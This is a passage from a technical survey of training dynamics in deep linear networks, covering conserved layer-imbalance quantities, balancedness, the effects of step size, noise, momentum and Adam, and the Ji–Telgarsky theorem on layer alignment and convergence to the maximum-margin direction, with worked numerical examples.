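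In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show that two layers of 2 × 2 weights have four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities, the three distinct entries of the symmetric matrix Δ_1. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that two-layer linear networks have no further independent conserved quantities, and gives an algorithm that counts the conserved quantities in particular deeper networks. There is still no general count for deep networks. For L square layers of width D, with a P of full rank, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that there are at most (L−1)D² independent conserved quantities, of which (L−1)D(D+1)/2 are known. With three layers of width 10, that means 110 are known and the total is at most 200.

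The starting imbalance restricts how the layers can differ in size and direction. Because rotations give no conservation law, it does not restrict which hidden directions the network uses, so it does not determine the final weights.

### What exact balance implies

If every imbalance matrix is zero at the start, they all stay zero under gradient flow. Adjacent layers then share their singular vectors and nonzero singular values, so one can choose the singular value decompositions layer by layer, from W_1 upward, to make every adjacent pair match. If P has a singular value s, each layer has the singular value s^(1/L).

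The choice of singular vectors matters when a singular value occurs more than once. Let W_1 and W_2 both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix. They are exactly balanced, but every unit vector is a top singular vector of each, so a computer might return u_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), whose overlap is 0. Arora and colleagues deal with this case in their proof. Two sets of singular vectors for the same repeated singular value can differ only by a rotation or reflection within the space they span, which does not affect the product of the layers. Balance therefore guarantees that aligned decompositions exist, but not that an arbitrary choice of singular vectors will match. A measurement of |v_(k+1) · u_k| is informative only if the top singular value is well separated from the second.

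Square orthogonal starting weights are exactly balanced, since W W^T and W^T W are both the identity. Random Gaussian weights are not, and the law then prevents gradient flow from ever balancing them. The unaligned network in the table of the first section has

Δ_1 = [0 4; 4 4],

and no amount of further training by gradient flow can remove it.

### Why small starting weights still become nearly aligned

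A constant imbalance matters less as the weights grow. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, W_1 is a column a and W_2 is a row b. The target function is multiplication by 4, the loss is squared error, and the input has unit variance. If training starts at a = (0.1, 0.1) and b = (0.1, 0), the two vectors are 45 degrees apart and Δ_1 = [0 0.01; 0.01 0.01].

Gradient flow has an exact solution here because a + b grows by the same factor that a − b shrinks by. Training ends at a ≈ (1.789, 0.897) and b ≈ (1.789, 0.892). It leaves the imbalance matrix unchanged but reduces the angle between the layers to 0.14 degrees. If the initial weights are ten times as large, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), the final angle is 14 degrees.

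The imbalance has to be small compared with the gaps between the squared singular values for the eigenvectors of W_k W_k^T and W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) to nearly coincide. The two matrices are then almost the same and have well-separated eigenvalues. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes the general pattern for a start near the origin, in which the layers' singular values stay nearly identical and their singular vectors are normally nearly aligned. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem relies on the same comparison, in a problem where the weights grow without limit.

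### How the end-to-end matrix moves

The rate of change of P is a sum over the layers, with each term containing the movement of one layer multiplied by all the others. Substituting the layer gradients gives

dP/dt = −Σ_j (W_L ... W_(j+1)) (W_L ... W_(j+1))^T G (W_(j−1) ... W_1)^T (W_(j−1) ... W_1),

which still depends on the individual layers. If the weights are balanced, though, the product of the L − j layers above layer j has singular values s^((L−j)/L), and its left singular vectors are those of P. The layers below j simplify in the same way. The result is the equation of Arora and colleagues:

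dP/dt = −Σ_(j=1)^L (P P^T)^((L−j)/L) G (P^T P)^((j−1)/L).

A fractional power of a symmetric matrix keeps the eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The equation no longer contains the individual layers or the widths of the hidden layers, only the depth L.

For L = 1 the equation reduces to dP/dt = −G, ordinary gradient flow on a single matrix. For deeper networks, each component of G gets its own multiplier. The component that links the left singular vector of P with strength s to the right singular vector with strength s' has the multiplier

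Σ_(j=1)^L s^(2(L−j)/L) s'^(2(j−1)/L).

When the two strengths are equal, this is L s^(2−2/L). The table gives the multipliers for a P with one strong direction (strength 4) and one weak direction (strength 0.01).

| Number of layers | Strong with strong | Strong with weak | Weak with weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 6.47 | 0.0065 |

Given equal gradients, the strong direction changes 400 times as fast as the weak one with two layers, and almost 3,000 times as fast with three. If G is diagonal in the singular directions of P, the equation becomes the mode equation of Saxe and colleagues, in which the factor u^(2−2/L) scales the gradient in the same way.

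For a single output, P is a row vector and the equation simplifies to

dP/dt = −‖P‖^(2−2/L) (G + (L−1) × the projection of G onto P).

Training speeds up as P moves away from zero, and the part of the gradient that lies along P is multiplied by L. If the weights start near zero, P is also the total movement so far. Arora and colleagues therefore compare the effect of depth to momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones, combined with an adaptive step size. They also prove that, with one output and more than two layers, no penalty added to the loss of a single-layer model can reproduce this motion, because the right-hand side is not the gradient of any function of P. The proof assumes that G is continuous near P = 0 and not zero there.

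Faster movement in strong directions does not always shorten training. Arora and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three layers on a regression task with 2,565 examples and 128 features, choosing the best step size for each. Depth slowed training slightly with the squared loss, in agreement with Saxe and colleagues, but made it much faster when the loss was the fourth power of the error.

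For example, suppose a model must learn two independent coordinates with targets 10 and 1. The gradient of the fourth-power loss is the cube of the error, so the step size must stay below 2/10² = 0.02 or the first coordinate diverges. At that step size, the second coordinate's error shrinks by at most 2% per step, and this rate falls as the error shrinks. In a two-layer network, the factor ‖P‖^(2−2/L) rises to about 10 once the first coordinate is nearly learned, so the second coordinate learns about ten times as fast. The first coordinate does not diverge because its error is small by then.

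The same factor makes very deep networks slow to move away from a start near zero. In these experiments, a four-layer network made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer network was still stuck after 100,000. Both learned immediately when every layer started near the identity matrix. Starting every layer exactly at the identity makes the network balanced.

### Finite steps

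Real training takes steps of a finite size η. Write g_k for the gradient of layer k. Replacing W_k by W_k − η g_k and expanding the products gives

new Δ_k = Δ_k + η² (g_k g_k^T − g_(k+1)^T g_(k+1)).

The terms proportional to η cancel by the same identity that proves the conservation law, leaving a change proportional to η² at each step. A fixed training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total drift is roughly proportional to η.

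For one weight per layer, a and b, with error r = s − ab, the update can be written exactly:

new (a² − b²) = (a² − b²)(1 − η² r²).

Discrete steps shrink the imbalance here as long as η|r| stays below √2. In the earlier example, with s = 2 and starting values a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, gradient flow keeps the imbalance a² − b² at 0.08, while gradient descent with η = 0.01 reduces it by about 3% over all of training.

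With matrices, finite steps can also create imbalance, but this need not disturb alignment. Take a balanced two-layer network with one output, W_1 = σ u v^T and W_2 = σ u^T. After one step, the layers are

W_1 = σ u (v^T − ηG) and W_2 = σ (1 − η G v) u^T.

The hidden direction u is unchanged, so the layers remain perfectly aligned. However, they stay balanced only if the gradient lies along v, because their squared norms now differ by σ² η² (‖G‖² − (G v)²).

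Du and colleagues measured how well the norm law holds in a network with three weight matrices and ReLU activations, trained on 1,000 data points with small steps. In one run, each layer started with a squared norm of about 0.1. After 10,000 steps, all three squared norms were near 43 and within about 2% of each other. In a second run, the squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The difference between the first two layers' squared norms rose only from about 9 to 9.9, while their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2.

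They also proved a bound for matrix factorization, which is a two-layer linear network fitted to a target matrix M of rank r. If the starting weights are small and random and the step size decreases in proportion to 1/t, then with high probability the imbalance stays below a chosen tolerance throughout training and the product of the layers ends within that tolerance of M. The squared step sizes have a finite sum, which limits how far the imbalance can drift, while the infinite sum of the step sizes still lets the weights move as far as necessary. Some earlier proofs of convergence relied on adding a penalty on the imbalance to the loss, but in Du and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent converged about as fast. For constant step sizes, they had a proof only for targets of rank one, where the two layers' strengths along the target direction stay within a constant factor of each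 other.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at a rate λ, so that dW_k/dt = −g_k − λ W_k. The gradient terms cancel as before, and the rest gives dΔ_k/dt = −2λ Δ_k, or

Δ_k(t) = e^(−2λt) Δ_k(0).

Weight decay with coefficient λ shrinks every entry of the imbalance matrix at the same rate, whatever the data. Weights that start balanced stay balanced, and Arora and colleagues' equation for P gains only the term −λLP. The decay can be slow. With ordinary settings of λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps to halve.

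Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, combined this decay with the effect of finite steps. In their formula, the difference of squared norms at time t is the starting difference times e^(−2λt), plus η times an accumulated difference between the two layers' squared gradient norms, in which older contributions have decayed. They tested it on VGG-16, a convolutional image network, trained on the Tiny ImageNet dataset with random batches of 256 images. The predicted difference between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers matched the measured one almost perfectly, channel by channel. The formula needs the gradient norms from the training run, so it can be used to explain the drift but not to predict it from the starting weights. With strong weight decay, the difference is easy to predict because it decays to zero.

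### Minibatch noise

The proof of the conservation law works for any data, including a single batch, so the terms of order η also cancel in every step of stochastic gradient descent, leaving only the η² term. Once a full-batch run has converged, its gradient is zero and the drift stops. With stochastic gradient descent, the batch gradients usually remain nonzero, so the drift continues for as long as training does.

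With one weight per layer, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η² r², where r is now the error signal of the current batch. If r keeps fluctuating, this imbalance decays to zero. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) contrasts gradient descent, which keeps the starting value of a² − b², with stochastic gradient descent, which converges to a² = b². Adding independent random noise to the weights instead makes them drift without limit, because such noise breaks the symmetry.

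For matrices, the noise leads to a different kind of balance. Write Ĝ for the batch version of G. In a two-layer network, the average drift vanishes when

W_2^T E[Ĝ Ĝ^T] W_2 = W_1 E[Ĝ^T Ĝ] W_1^T,

where E is the average over batches. Suppose there is one output and ten inputs, and that the noise is independent and equally strong for each input. The condition becomes W_1 W_1^T = 10 W_2^T W_2. The layers are then aligned, but the squared norm of the first is ten times that of the second. If the noise is uneven, the two layers need not share singular vectors at all.

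In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that each direction of symmetry of this type has exactly one such equilibrium (possibly at infinity), provided that noise or weight decay keeps acting. The weights move toward the same equilibrium wherever they start. In their matrix factorization experiment, stochastic gradient descent reached the predicted solution, while full-batch gradient descent from the same start ended an order of magnitude away. When the step size is small relative to the batch size, the weights approach the equilibrium slowly, mostly after the loss has fallen.

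Nguyen and Montúfar looked for this drift in a language model trained with constant steps. Its attention layers contain pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product, so the conservation law applies to them despite the nonlinearities elsewhere. The conserved quantities stayed approximately constant while the loss fell, but for some blocks of weights they became less well conserved as training went on.

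### Momentum and Adam

In the limit of small steps, a standard model of momentum is d²W/dt² + τ dW/dt = −g, where τ acts as friction. Let V_1 and V_2 be the velocities of two neighbouring layers. Differentiating the imbalance matrix twice and cancelling the gradient terms gives

d²Δ_1/dt² + τ dΔ_1/dt = 2 (V_1 V_1^T − V_2^T V_2).

The imbalance now changes whenever the layers move at different speeds, even with infinitely small steps. Strong friction makes this change small, which brings back the conservation law for gradient flow.

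Marcotte and colleagues determined which quantities training with momentum conserves. For two linear layers with r hidden units, where r is small compared with the numbers of inputs and outputs, there are r(r+1)/2 independent conserved quantities under gradient flow but only r(r−1)/2 with momentum. With momentum, these quantities depend on time and on the velocities of the weights. They come from the rotational symmetries of the hidden layer, which give no conservation law under gradient flow. A two-layer ReLU network has no conserved quantities when trained with momentum.

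Kunin and colleagues found that under most standard settings, solutions with momentum differ from those without it mainly in their time scale. With a momentum coefficient of 0.99, their equations predict oscillations, which they confirmed in VGG-16 for another conserved quantity, the column sums of the last layer.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, can change the imbalance at order η instead of η². It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, but the cancellation in the proof requires both layers to have the same step size. If the gradients are steady, Adam moves every weight by about η per step regardless of the gradient's size. In the example with s = 2, a and b then rise at equal speed, which conserves a − b instead of a² − b². The weights end at about 1.52 and 1.32, and a² − b² grows from 0.08 to 0.57.

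This calculation is idealized. Du and colleagues listed adaptive methods as an open problem in 2018. Arora and colleagues trained linear networks with Adam and found that depth still sped up training on the fourth-power loss, but their theory does not cover Adam.

### Steps at the edge of stability

Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there, meaning the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, is below 2/η. For one weight per layer, every pair with ab = s is a minimum, and its sharpness is a² + b². The balanced minimum has the smallest sharpness, 2s. Unbalanced minima are sharper, so the step size limits the imbalance that training can end with:

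(a² − b²)² < (2/η)² − 4s².

For s = 5, the final a² − b² can be at most 38.7 with a step size of 0.05 and at most 4.8 with a step size of 0.18. At 0.2, even the balanced minimum becomes unstable.

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied this threshold in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*. With a step size just below it, gradient descent oscillates for a while, which removes some of the imbalance, and then settles at a minimum that is still unbalanced. Above the threshold the oscillation never stops, so the error r never stays at zero and the factor 1 − η² r² keeps shrinking the imbalance toward zero. For deeper networks, they show that the sharpness of the balanced minimum is L s_1^(2−2/L), where s_1 is the largest singular value of the target, and that no other global minimum is flatter. In an experiment with three 50 × 50 layers and target singular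 values of 10, 9.5 and 9, the imbalance fell steadily to zero once the step size was large enough to keep all three directions oscillating.

The loss doesn't converge at such step sizes, so they suggest starting with large steps and reducing them later, which would leave the weights at a flat and nearly balanced minimum. Their theorem covers only a limited range of step sizes above the threshold, and only small starting weights in which the last layer is zero and the others are multiples of the identity. It also covers only the singular values. From these starting weights, the singular vectors line up with each other and with the target after at most one step. How they would align from a general start at such large step sizes is still an open question.

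## 2018: the Ji–Telgarsky theorem

In 2018, Ji and Telgarsky proved that with the logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow without bound and the misalignment between layers disappears in the limit. They also proved that the loss falls to zero, which is not obvious because the loss is not convex in the weights. With the squared loss, by contrast, the weights stop growing once the network fits the data, so the fixed imbalance leaves a little misalignment.

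### The setting and the theorem

The training data are n inputs x_i, each of length at most 1, with labels y_i of +1 or −1, and some linear function classifies all of them correctly. The network has L weight matrices, whose product is P, and one output, so its last matrix W_L is a row vector. If z_i = y_i x_i, the network classifies example i correctly exactly when P z_i is positive.

The training loss is the average of ℓ(P z_i) over the examples, where ℓ can be any continuously differentiable function that strictly decreases from infinity to zero. Examples include the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) and the exponential loss e^(−m). The squared loss does not qualify because it rises again when the output overshoots its target.

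The starting weights must satisfy two conditions. The gradient must not be zero, and the initial loss must be no larger than ℓ(0), the loss of a network that always outputs zero (0.69 for the logistic loss). Theorem 2.2 of the paper then gives four results for gradient flow:

- The loss tends to 0.
- The Frobenius norm of every layer tends to infinity.
- Each layer, divided by its norm, approaches the rank-one matrix u_k v_k^T.
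- For every pair of neighbouring layers, |v_(k+1) · u_k| tends to 1.

In the limit, the network therefore projects the input onto a single direction, v_1, and passes the result from layer to layer without loss. Ji and Telgarsky illustrated this with a three-layer linear network trained on two well-separated circles of points. Each layer flattened the points further toward a line, and the next layer's top right singular vector lay along that line.

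The theorem covers every depth and width, and the starting weights need not be small or balanced. But the initial loss must be at most ℓ(0), and a small random start has about an even chance of beginning slightly above that, because flipping the sign of the last layer turns P into −P. Setting W_1 = 0 and choosing the other layers so that their product is not zero always works, since the initial loss is then exactly ℓ(0).

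Training can fail if the condition does not hold. One example is a network with one weight per layer, one data point and the loss e^(−w_1 w_2), starting from w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1. Both weights shrink toward zero at the same speed, and the loss falls from 2.72 toward 1 but never below it. In this small network, failure requires the two weights to be exactly equal in size. If they differ even slightly, the smaller one changes sign, the product becomes positive and the loss goes to zero. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

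### Why the weights must grow

Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the integral of this squared length over training is at most the initial loss, a bound the proof uses twice.

Suppose first that every layer's norm stays below some number R. Then the outputs are bounded, so the slope of ℓ there stays bounded away from zero. Every z_i has a component of at least γ along the maximum-margin direction, where γ is the largest margin that any unit vector achieves. The examples' contributions to G, the gradient with respect to P, therefore all have the same sign along this direction and cannot cancel. So the length of G stays above some positive constant.

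The gradient of the first layer is (W_L ... W_2)^T G, and its norm is the norm of W_L ... W_2 times the norm of G. The gradient can be close to zero only if W_L ... W_2 is, but then P is also close to zero and the loss is close to ℓ(0). This cannot happen after training has begun, because the loss started at or below ℓ(0) and has fallen since.

The norm of the first layer's gradient therefore stays above some positive number ε(R) while the weights remain inside this region. The loss falls at a rate of at least ε(R)² there and can't go below zero, so gradient flow can spend only a finite time in the region. This holds for every R, so the largest layer norm is unbounded. By the conservation law, the difference between the squared norms of any two layers stays constant during training, so every layer's norm is unbounded.

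### How growth aligns the layers

Large layers can still have a small product. For example, W_1 = [10 0; 0 0] and W_2 = (0, 10) both have norm 10, but their product is zero. Ji and Telgarsky's Lemma 2.6 rules this out for layers that have grown a long way under gradient flow. It relies on a constant that depends only on the starting weights:

D = max_k ‖W_k(0)‖_F² − ‖W_L(0)‖_F² + Σ_k ‖Δ_k‖₂,

where ‖Δ_k‖₂ is the largest singular value of the imbalance matrix between layers k and k + 1. Balanced starting weights have D = 0.

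The lemma first limits how far each layer is from rank one. The quantity ‖W_k‖_F² − ‖W_k‖₂² is the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the largest; call it the excess of layer k. The last layer is a row vector, which has only one singular value, so its excess is zero. Now compare layer k with layer k + 1. By the conservation law, their squared Frobenius norms differ by a constant. The law also gives

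σ_k² ≥ v_(k+1)^T W_k W_k^T v_(k+1) = σ_(k+1)² + v_(k+1)^T Δ_k v_(k+1) ≥ σ_(k+1)² − ‖Δ_k‖₂,

where σ_k is the largest singular value of layer k. Moving one layer down can therefore raise the excess only by a fixed amount. Adding these amounts from the last layer down to layer k shows that the excess of every layer is at most D at all times.

This step requires the network to have a single output. With several outputs, the last layer can have many large singular values, so the chain need not start from zero.

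The lemma then limits the misalignment. Consider how strongly layer k + 1 amplifies u_k, the direction in which layer k has its strongest output. By the conservation law, ‖W_(k+1) u_k‖² is at least σ_k² − ‖W_k(0)‖₂². But W_(k+1) has an excess of at most D, so it can amplify a direction strongly only if that direction lies close to v_(k+1). Its amplification of u_k is at most (v_(k+1) · u_k)² σ_(k+1)² + D. Combining these inequalities with a similar comparison of σ_k and σ_(k+1) gives

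(v_(k+1) · u_k)² ≥ 1 − (D + ‖W_(k+1)(0)‖₂² + ‖W_k(0)‖₂²) / ‖W_(k+1)‖₂².

The numerator depends only on the starting weights, and the denominator grows without limit, so the fixed imbalance becomes negligible.

### A worked example

In a two-layer example, the initial weights are W_1 = [0.1 0; 0 0.1] and W_2 = (0.1, 0), and the data points are z_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and z_2 = (0.8, −0.6). The initial product P = (0.01, 0) classifies both points correctly, so the initial loss is below ℓ(0).

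The largest squared Frobenius norm is 0.02 (first layer), and the last layer's is 0.01. The imbalance matrix is [0 0; 0 0.01], whose largest singular value is 0.01. Hence D = 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Both layers start with a largest singular value of 0.1, so the lemma gives

(v_2 · u_1)² ≥ 1 − 0.04/‖W_2‖².

At the start, the right side is −3, so the bound is uninformative. It has to be, because W_1 is then a multiple of the identity and has no unique top singular vector. The bound becomes informative when ‖W_2‖ passes 0.2, and it reaches 0.96 when ‖W_2‖ is 1 and 0.99 when ‖W_2‖ is 2.

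The actual misalignment can be much smaller than the lemma's upper bound. In this example, W_1 W_1^T always equals W_2^T W_2 plus the matrix [0 0; 0 0.01]. A calculation with 2 × 2 matrices then shows that the angle δ between u_1 and v_2 satisfies sin 2δ ≤ 0.01/‖W_2‖². The table compares the two bounds and lists the estimated time that training with the logistic loss takes to reach each norm.

| Norm of W_2 | Approximate training time | Lemma's lower bound on (v_2 · u_1)² | Largest angle under the lemma | Largest angle by direct calculation |
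|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.960 | 11.5° | 0.29° |
| 2 | 14 | 0.990 | 5.7° | 0.07° |
| 3 | 90 | 0.996 | 3.8° | 0.03° |
| 4 | 5,700 | 0.9975 | 2.9° | 0.02° |
| 5 | 2,000,000 | 0.998 | 2.3° | 0.01° |

The times are calculated by assuming that the layers are balanced and that P points along the maximum-margin direction, which is nearly true once the weights have grown. The output on both points is then q = 0.707 ‖W_2‖², which grows from q = 0.007 according to dq/dt = √2 q/(1 + e^q).

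The direct calculation also gives a faster rate. The lemma bounds the angle only by a multiple of 1/‖W_2‖, whereas in the example the angle shrinks at least as fast as 1/‖W_2‖². The same improvement holds in general, because when two symmetric matrices have one dominant eigenvalue each, the angle between their top eigenvectors is at most about the size of their difference divided by that eigenvalue.

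### How alignment drives the loss to zero

Having shown that the layers grow and align, Ji and Telgarsky prove by contradiction that the network also learns the task. Suppose the loss stays above some positive number forever. Then at every moment at least one example has a substantial loss, and it contributes a push of at least a fixed size toward the maximum-margin direction. The length of G therefore stays above a positive constant.

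Once the layers are large, they are nearly aligned, so the length of W_L ... W_2 is at least half the product of the layers' norms. If the loss did not fall to zero, the first layer's gradient would then be the product of a large number and a number bounded away from zero. Gradient flow spends only a finite time at small norms, so this large gradient would act for an infinite time and reduce the loss by more than its initial value, which is impossible. The loss therefore falls to zero. Since no finite weights have zero loss, every layer's norm tends to infinity, and by the bounds in Lemma 2.6 the alignment becomes perfect in the limit.

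Results on the loss surface could not have replaced this argument. A general theorem from 2016 shows that gradient descent with small steps almost surely avoids saddle points with a direction of negative curvature, so if it converges, it converges to a local minimum. Here the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the theorem doesn't show that the loss goes to zero.

### How slowly the bound tightens

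In the table, raising the norm from 4 to 5 takes about 350 times as long as reaching 4, because the loss has an exponential tail. If all L layers are aligned and have norm r, the output on the closest examples is γ r^L, and their contribution to the gradient is proportional to e^(−γ r^L). Each further unit of output takes about e times as long as the last, so γ r^L grows roughly like ln t.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that this growth law is tight. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to (ln t)^(1/L), and the loss falls in proportion to 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/L)). Their result covers all homogeneous networks trained with the logistic or exponential loss.

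Given this growth, Lemma 2.6 implies that the bound on 1 − (v_(k+1) · u_k)² shrinks like (ln t)^(−2/L). To halve the bound, ln t must grow by a factor of 2^(L/2). Starting from t = 1,000, the bound halves by t = 10^6 with two layers, 10^12 with four, and 10^96 with ten.

These times measure how long a guarantee takes to improve, and deep networks may align faster. The direct estimate from the eigenvalue gap falls twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, like (ln t)^(−4/L), and its starting value can be tiny. If the starting weights are small, nearly all the alignment happens while the weights first grow to ordinary size, as in the first two rows of the table. Only a network that starts with a large imbalance depends on the slow growth at the end of training to align.

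### The maximum-margin direction

Layer alignment alone does not determine the input direction v_1. Ji and Telgarsky prove in Theorem 2.8 that, for the logistic and exponential losses, v_1 and the direction of P both converge to the maximum-margin direction ū. Depth therefore does not change which classifier gradient flow finds. In the worked example, the two points are perpendicular vectors of equal length, so ū lies halfway between them, at (0.99, 0.14), and the margin γ is 0.707.

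The proof splits P into a part along ū and a part perpendicular to it. The support vectors are the examples closest to the boundary, and each has a component of exactly γ along ū. If the perpendicular part of P is large, at least one support vector has a negative inner product with it, which lowers that example's output. Because the loss has an exponential tail, this example then has far more weight in the gradient than the examples whose outputs the perpendicular part raises. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the perpendicular part, or at least does not enlarge it.

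Ji and Telgarsky compute how large the perpendicular part must be for this to happen. The threshold is (1 + ln n)/α for the exponential loss and 2n/(eα) for the logistic loss, where α measures how strongly the support vectors oppose the perpendicular direction they oppose least. In the example, α is 0.707 and the logistic threshold is about 2.1.

Layer alignment connects this fact about P to the first layer. If the rows of W_1 keep a fixed share of their length perpendicular to ū, then v_1 does too, and so does P, because P lies nearly along v_1. As P grows, its perpendicular part passes the threshold, and the perpendicular part of W_1 stops growing. But W_1 as a whole keeps growing, so its perpendicular share shrinks below any fixed level.

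The theorem is equivalent to a statement about the network obtained by dividing every layer by its Frobenius norm. As training proceeds, this network's smallest output on the z_i approaches γ, the largest value that any choice of layers with norm 1 can achieve.

#### What earlier work had assumed

A few months earlier, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, had derived the same limit direction for fully connected linear networks of any depth trained with the exponential loss. Their theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin, and that the gradient with respect to P converges in direction. They made these assumptions to study which classifier training finds separately from whether training succeeds.

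Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to the logistic loss and other losses that fall faster than any power of the output, under the same three assumptions. They also showed that the maximum-margin result can fail for losses with a polynomial tail, such as 1/m², because these losses give too much weight to examples far from the boundary.

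Ji and Telgarsky point out that assumptions about the training process are hard to justify, particularly the one about gradients. They replace all three with conditions that one can check before training starts. This requires an extra condition on the data and, at first, very small steps.

The limit direction depends on the network having independent weights in every layer. Gunasekar and colleagues found that linear convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions, favour classifiers with few frequency components, and that this preference grows stronger with depth. A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), also describes linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, which maximise a different kind of margin. All these networks can represent every linear classifier, so the difference comes entirely from training.

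#### Removing the condition on the support vectors

Theorem 2.8 assumes that the support vectors span the input space, or at least the space that the data span. This is a strong condition, because data drawn from a continuous distribution in d dimensions almost surely have at most d support vectors, and the condition requires exactly d.

A small example violates this assumption. Let z_1 = (0.5, 0) and z_2 = (0.8, 0.3). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), with margin 0.5, and only z_1 is a support vector. Since z_1 has no component in the perpendicular direction, α is zero, and nothing pushes P back if it drifts in that direction. The proof therefore fails, even though the drift becomes harmless. Only z_2 pushes P in the perpendicular direction, and its push fades much faster than that of z_1 because the network's output grows faster on z_2.

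In 2020 Ji and Telgarsky dropped this condition. Their Proposition 4.4 gives rank-one layers, alignment and the maximum-margin direction for any linearly separable data. It follows from their result on weight–gradient alignment, which implies layer alignment in a linear network with one output. Weight–gradient alignment also fixes v_1, because the rows of the first layer's gradient are multiples of G, and G is a weighted sum of the z_i. The weights in this sum fall exponentially with each example's output, so only the support vectors contribute in the limit. This makes v_1 a positive combination of its own support vectors, and so the maximum-margin direction.

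The 2020 result requires the sum of the losses over the examples, not their average, to start below ℓ(0). The 2018 condition is weaker, but under it the loss goes to zero, so the sum eventually falls below ℓ(0) and the 2020 result applies from then on. Together, the two theorems prove convergence to the maximum-margin direction for all linearly separable data, from any start that satisfies the 2018 conditions.

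*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) states the result in terms of the total weight norm. If the loss falls below a fixed threshold at some time, gradient flow on a fully connected linear network of any depth converges in direction to a network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those whose output on every z_i is at least 1. Like the smallest factorizations of a fixed P, such a network has aligned and balanced layers.

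### Gradient descent with finite steps

The proof for gradient flow relies on the loss never increasing, which a step that is too large can violate. How large is too large depends on the weights, because the loss surface curves more sharply as they grow. Ji and Telgarsky show that if all layers have norm at most R, with R at least 1, then a step size of 1/β(R) is safe, where for the logistic loss

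β(R) = 2.5 L² R^(2L−2).

The weights grow forever, so no fixed R can bound the layer norms throughout training. Ji and Telgarsky therefore raise R whenever the largest layer norm comes within 1 of it, and shrink the step size accordingly. The loss then never increases, and gradient descent gives the same results as gradient flow, including convergence to the maximum-margin direction for the logistic loss.

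The rule allows only very small steps in deep networks. If the largest layer has norm 1, R is at least 2, so the step can be at most 1/40 with two layers and 1/2,560 with four. If its norm is 2, the limits are 1/90 and 1/29,160.

Ji and Telgarsky also show that the changes of order η² that finite steps cause in the imbalance matrices add up to at most twice the initial loss over all of training. Because the layers' norms go to infinity, any finite change is eventually negligible, and the proof still works with slightly larger constants. Three times the initial loss is added to the numerator in the alignment bound.

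This makes a large difference in the worked example, where the initial logistic loss is 0.69 and the bound becomes 1 − 2.1/‖W_2‖². To guarantee 0.99, ‖W_2‖ must reach 14.5 instead of 2, which would take a training time of around 10^62. The bound is weak because it replaces each squared step size η² with η, as if steps could be as large as 1. In this example the step-size rule never allows a step above 0.1, so the real drift is at least ten times smaller than the bound allows.

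Ji and Telgarsky listed practical step sizes, such as constant ones, as an open problem. Lyu and Li solved part of it a year later. For networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights, which includes deep linear networks, the rates they proved for the growth of the weights and the decay of the loss also hold for gradient descent with a sufficiently small constant step. Their results also allow the step to grow roughly in inverse proportion to the loss, which compensates for the vanishing gradients. When they trained convolutional networks on the MNIST digits this way, the loss fell below 10^(−800) within 9,000 passes through the data, and the margin rose much faster than with constant steps.

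### How fast the direction converges

Ji and Telgarsky's theorems are asymptotic: they give the limit but no time by which P comes within a given angle of it. For a single weight matrix, researchers know the answer. Nacson and colleagues restate a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, by which gradient descent produces weights

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) stays bounded. The length of w grows like ln t while the error stays roughly the same size, so the angle shrinks only like 1/ln t. Cutting the angle to a tenth means multiplying ln t by ten, which takes training from 1,000 steps to 10^30. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so the decision boundary keeps moving long after the network classifies every training example correctly.

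Nacson and colleagues extended their analysis to fully connected linear networks, assuming again that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. The analysis suggests that adding layers slows the convergence only marginally, even in the limit of infinite depth. This fits the growth law of Lyu and Li, under which each layer's norm grows more slowly in a deeper network, but the product of the norms grows like ln t at every depth.

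Recent work on a single layer has sped up training, but the rate for ordinary gradient descent is still slow. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists the known rates at which the margin approaches its maximum. The gap shrinks like 1/ln t for gradient descent, like 1/t when each step is divided by the size of the gradient, and like (ln t)/t² for accelerated methods. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) calls the approach to the maximum-margin direction "notoriously slow" and looks for a weaker kind of alignment that occurs earlier in training.

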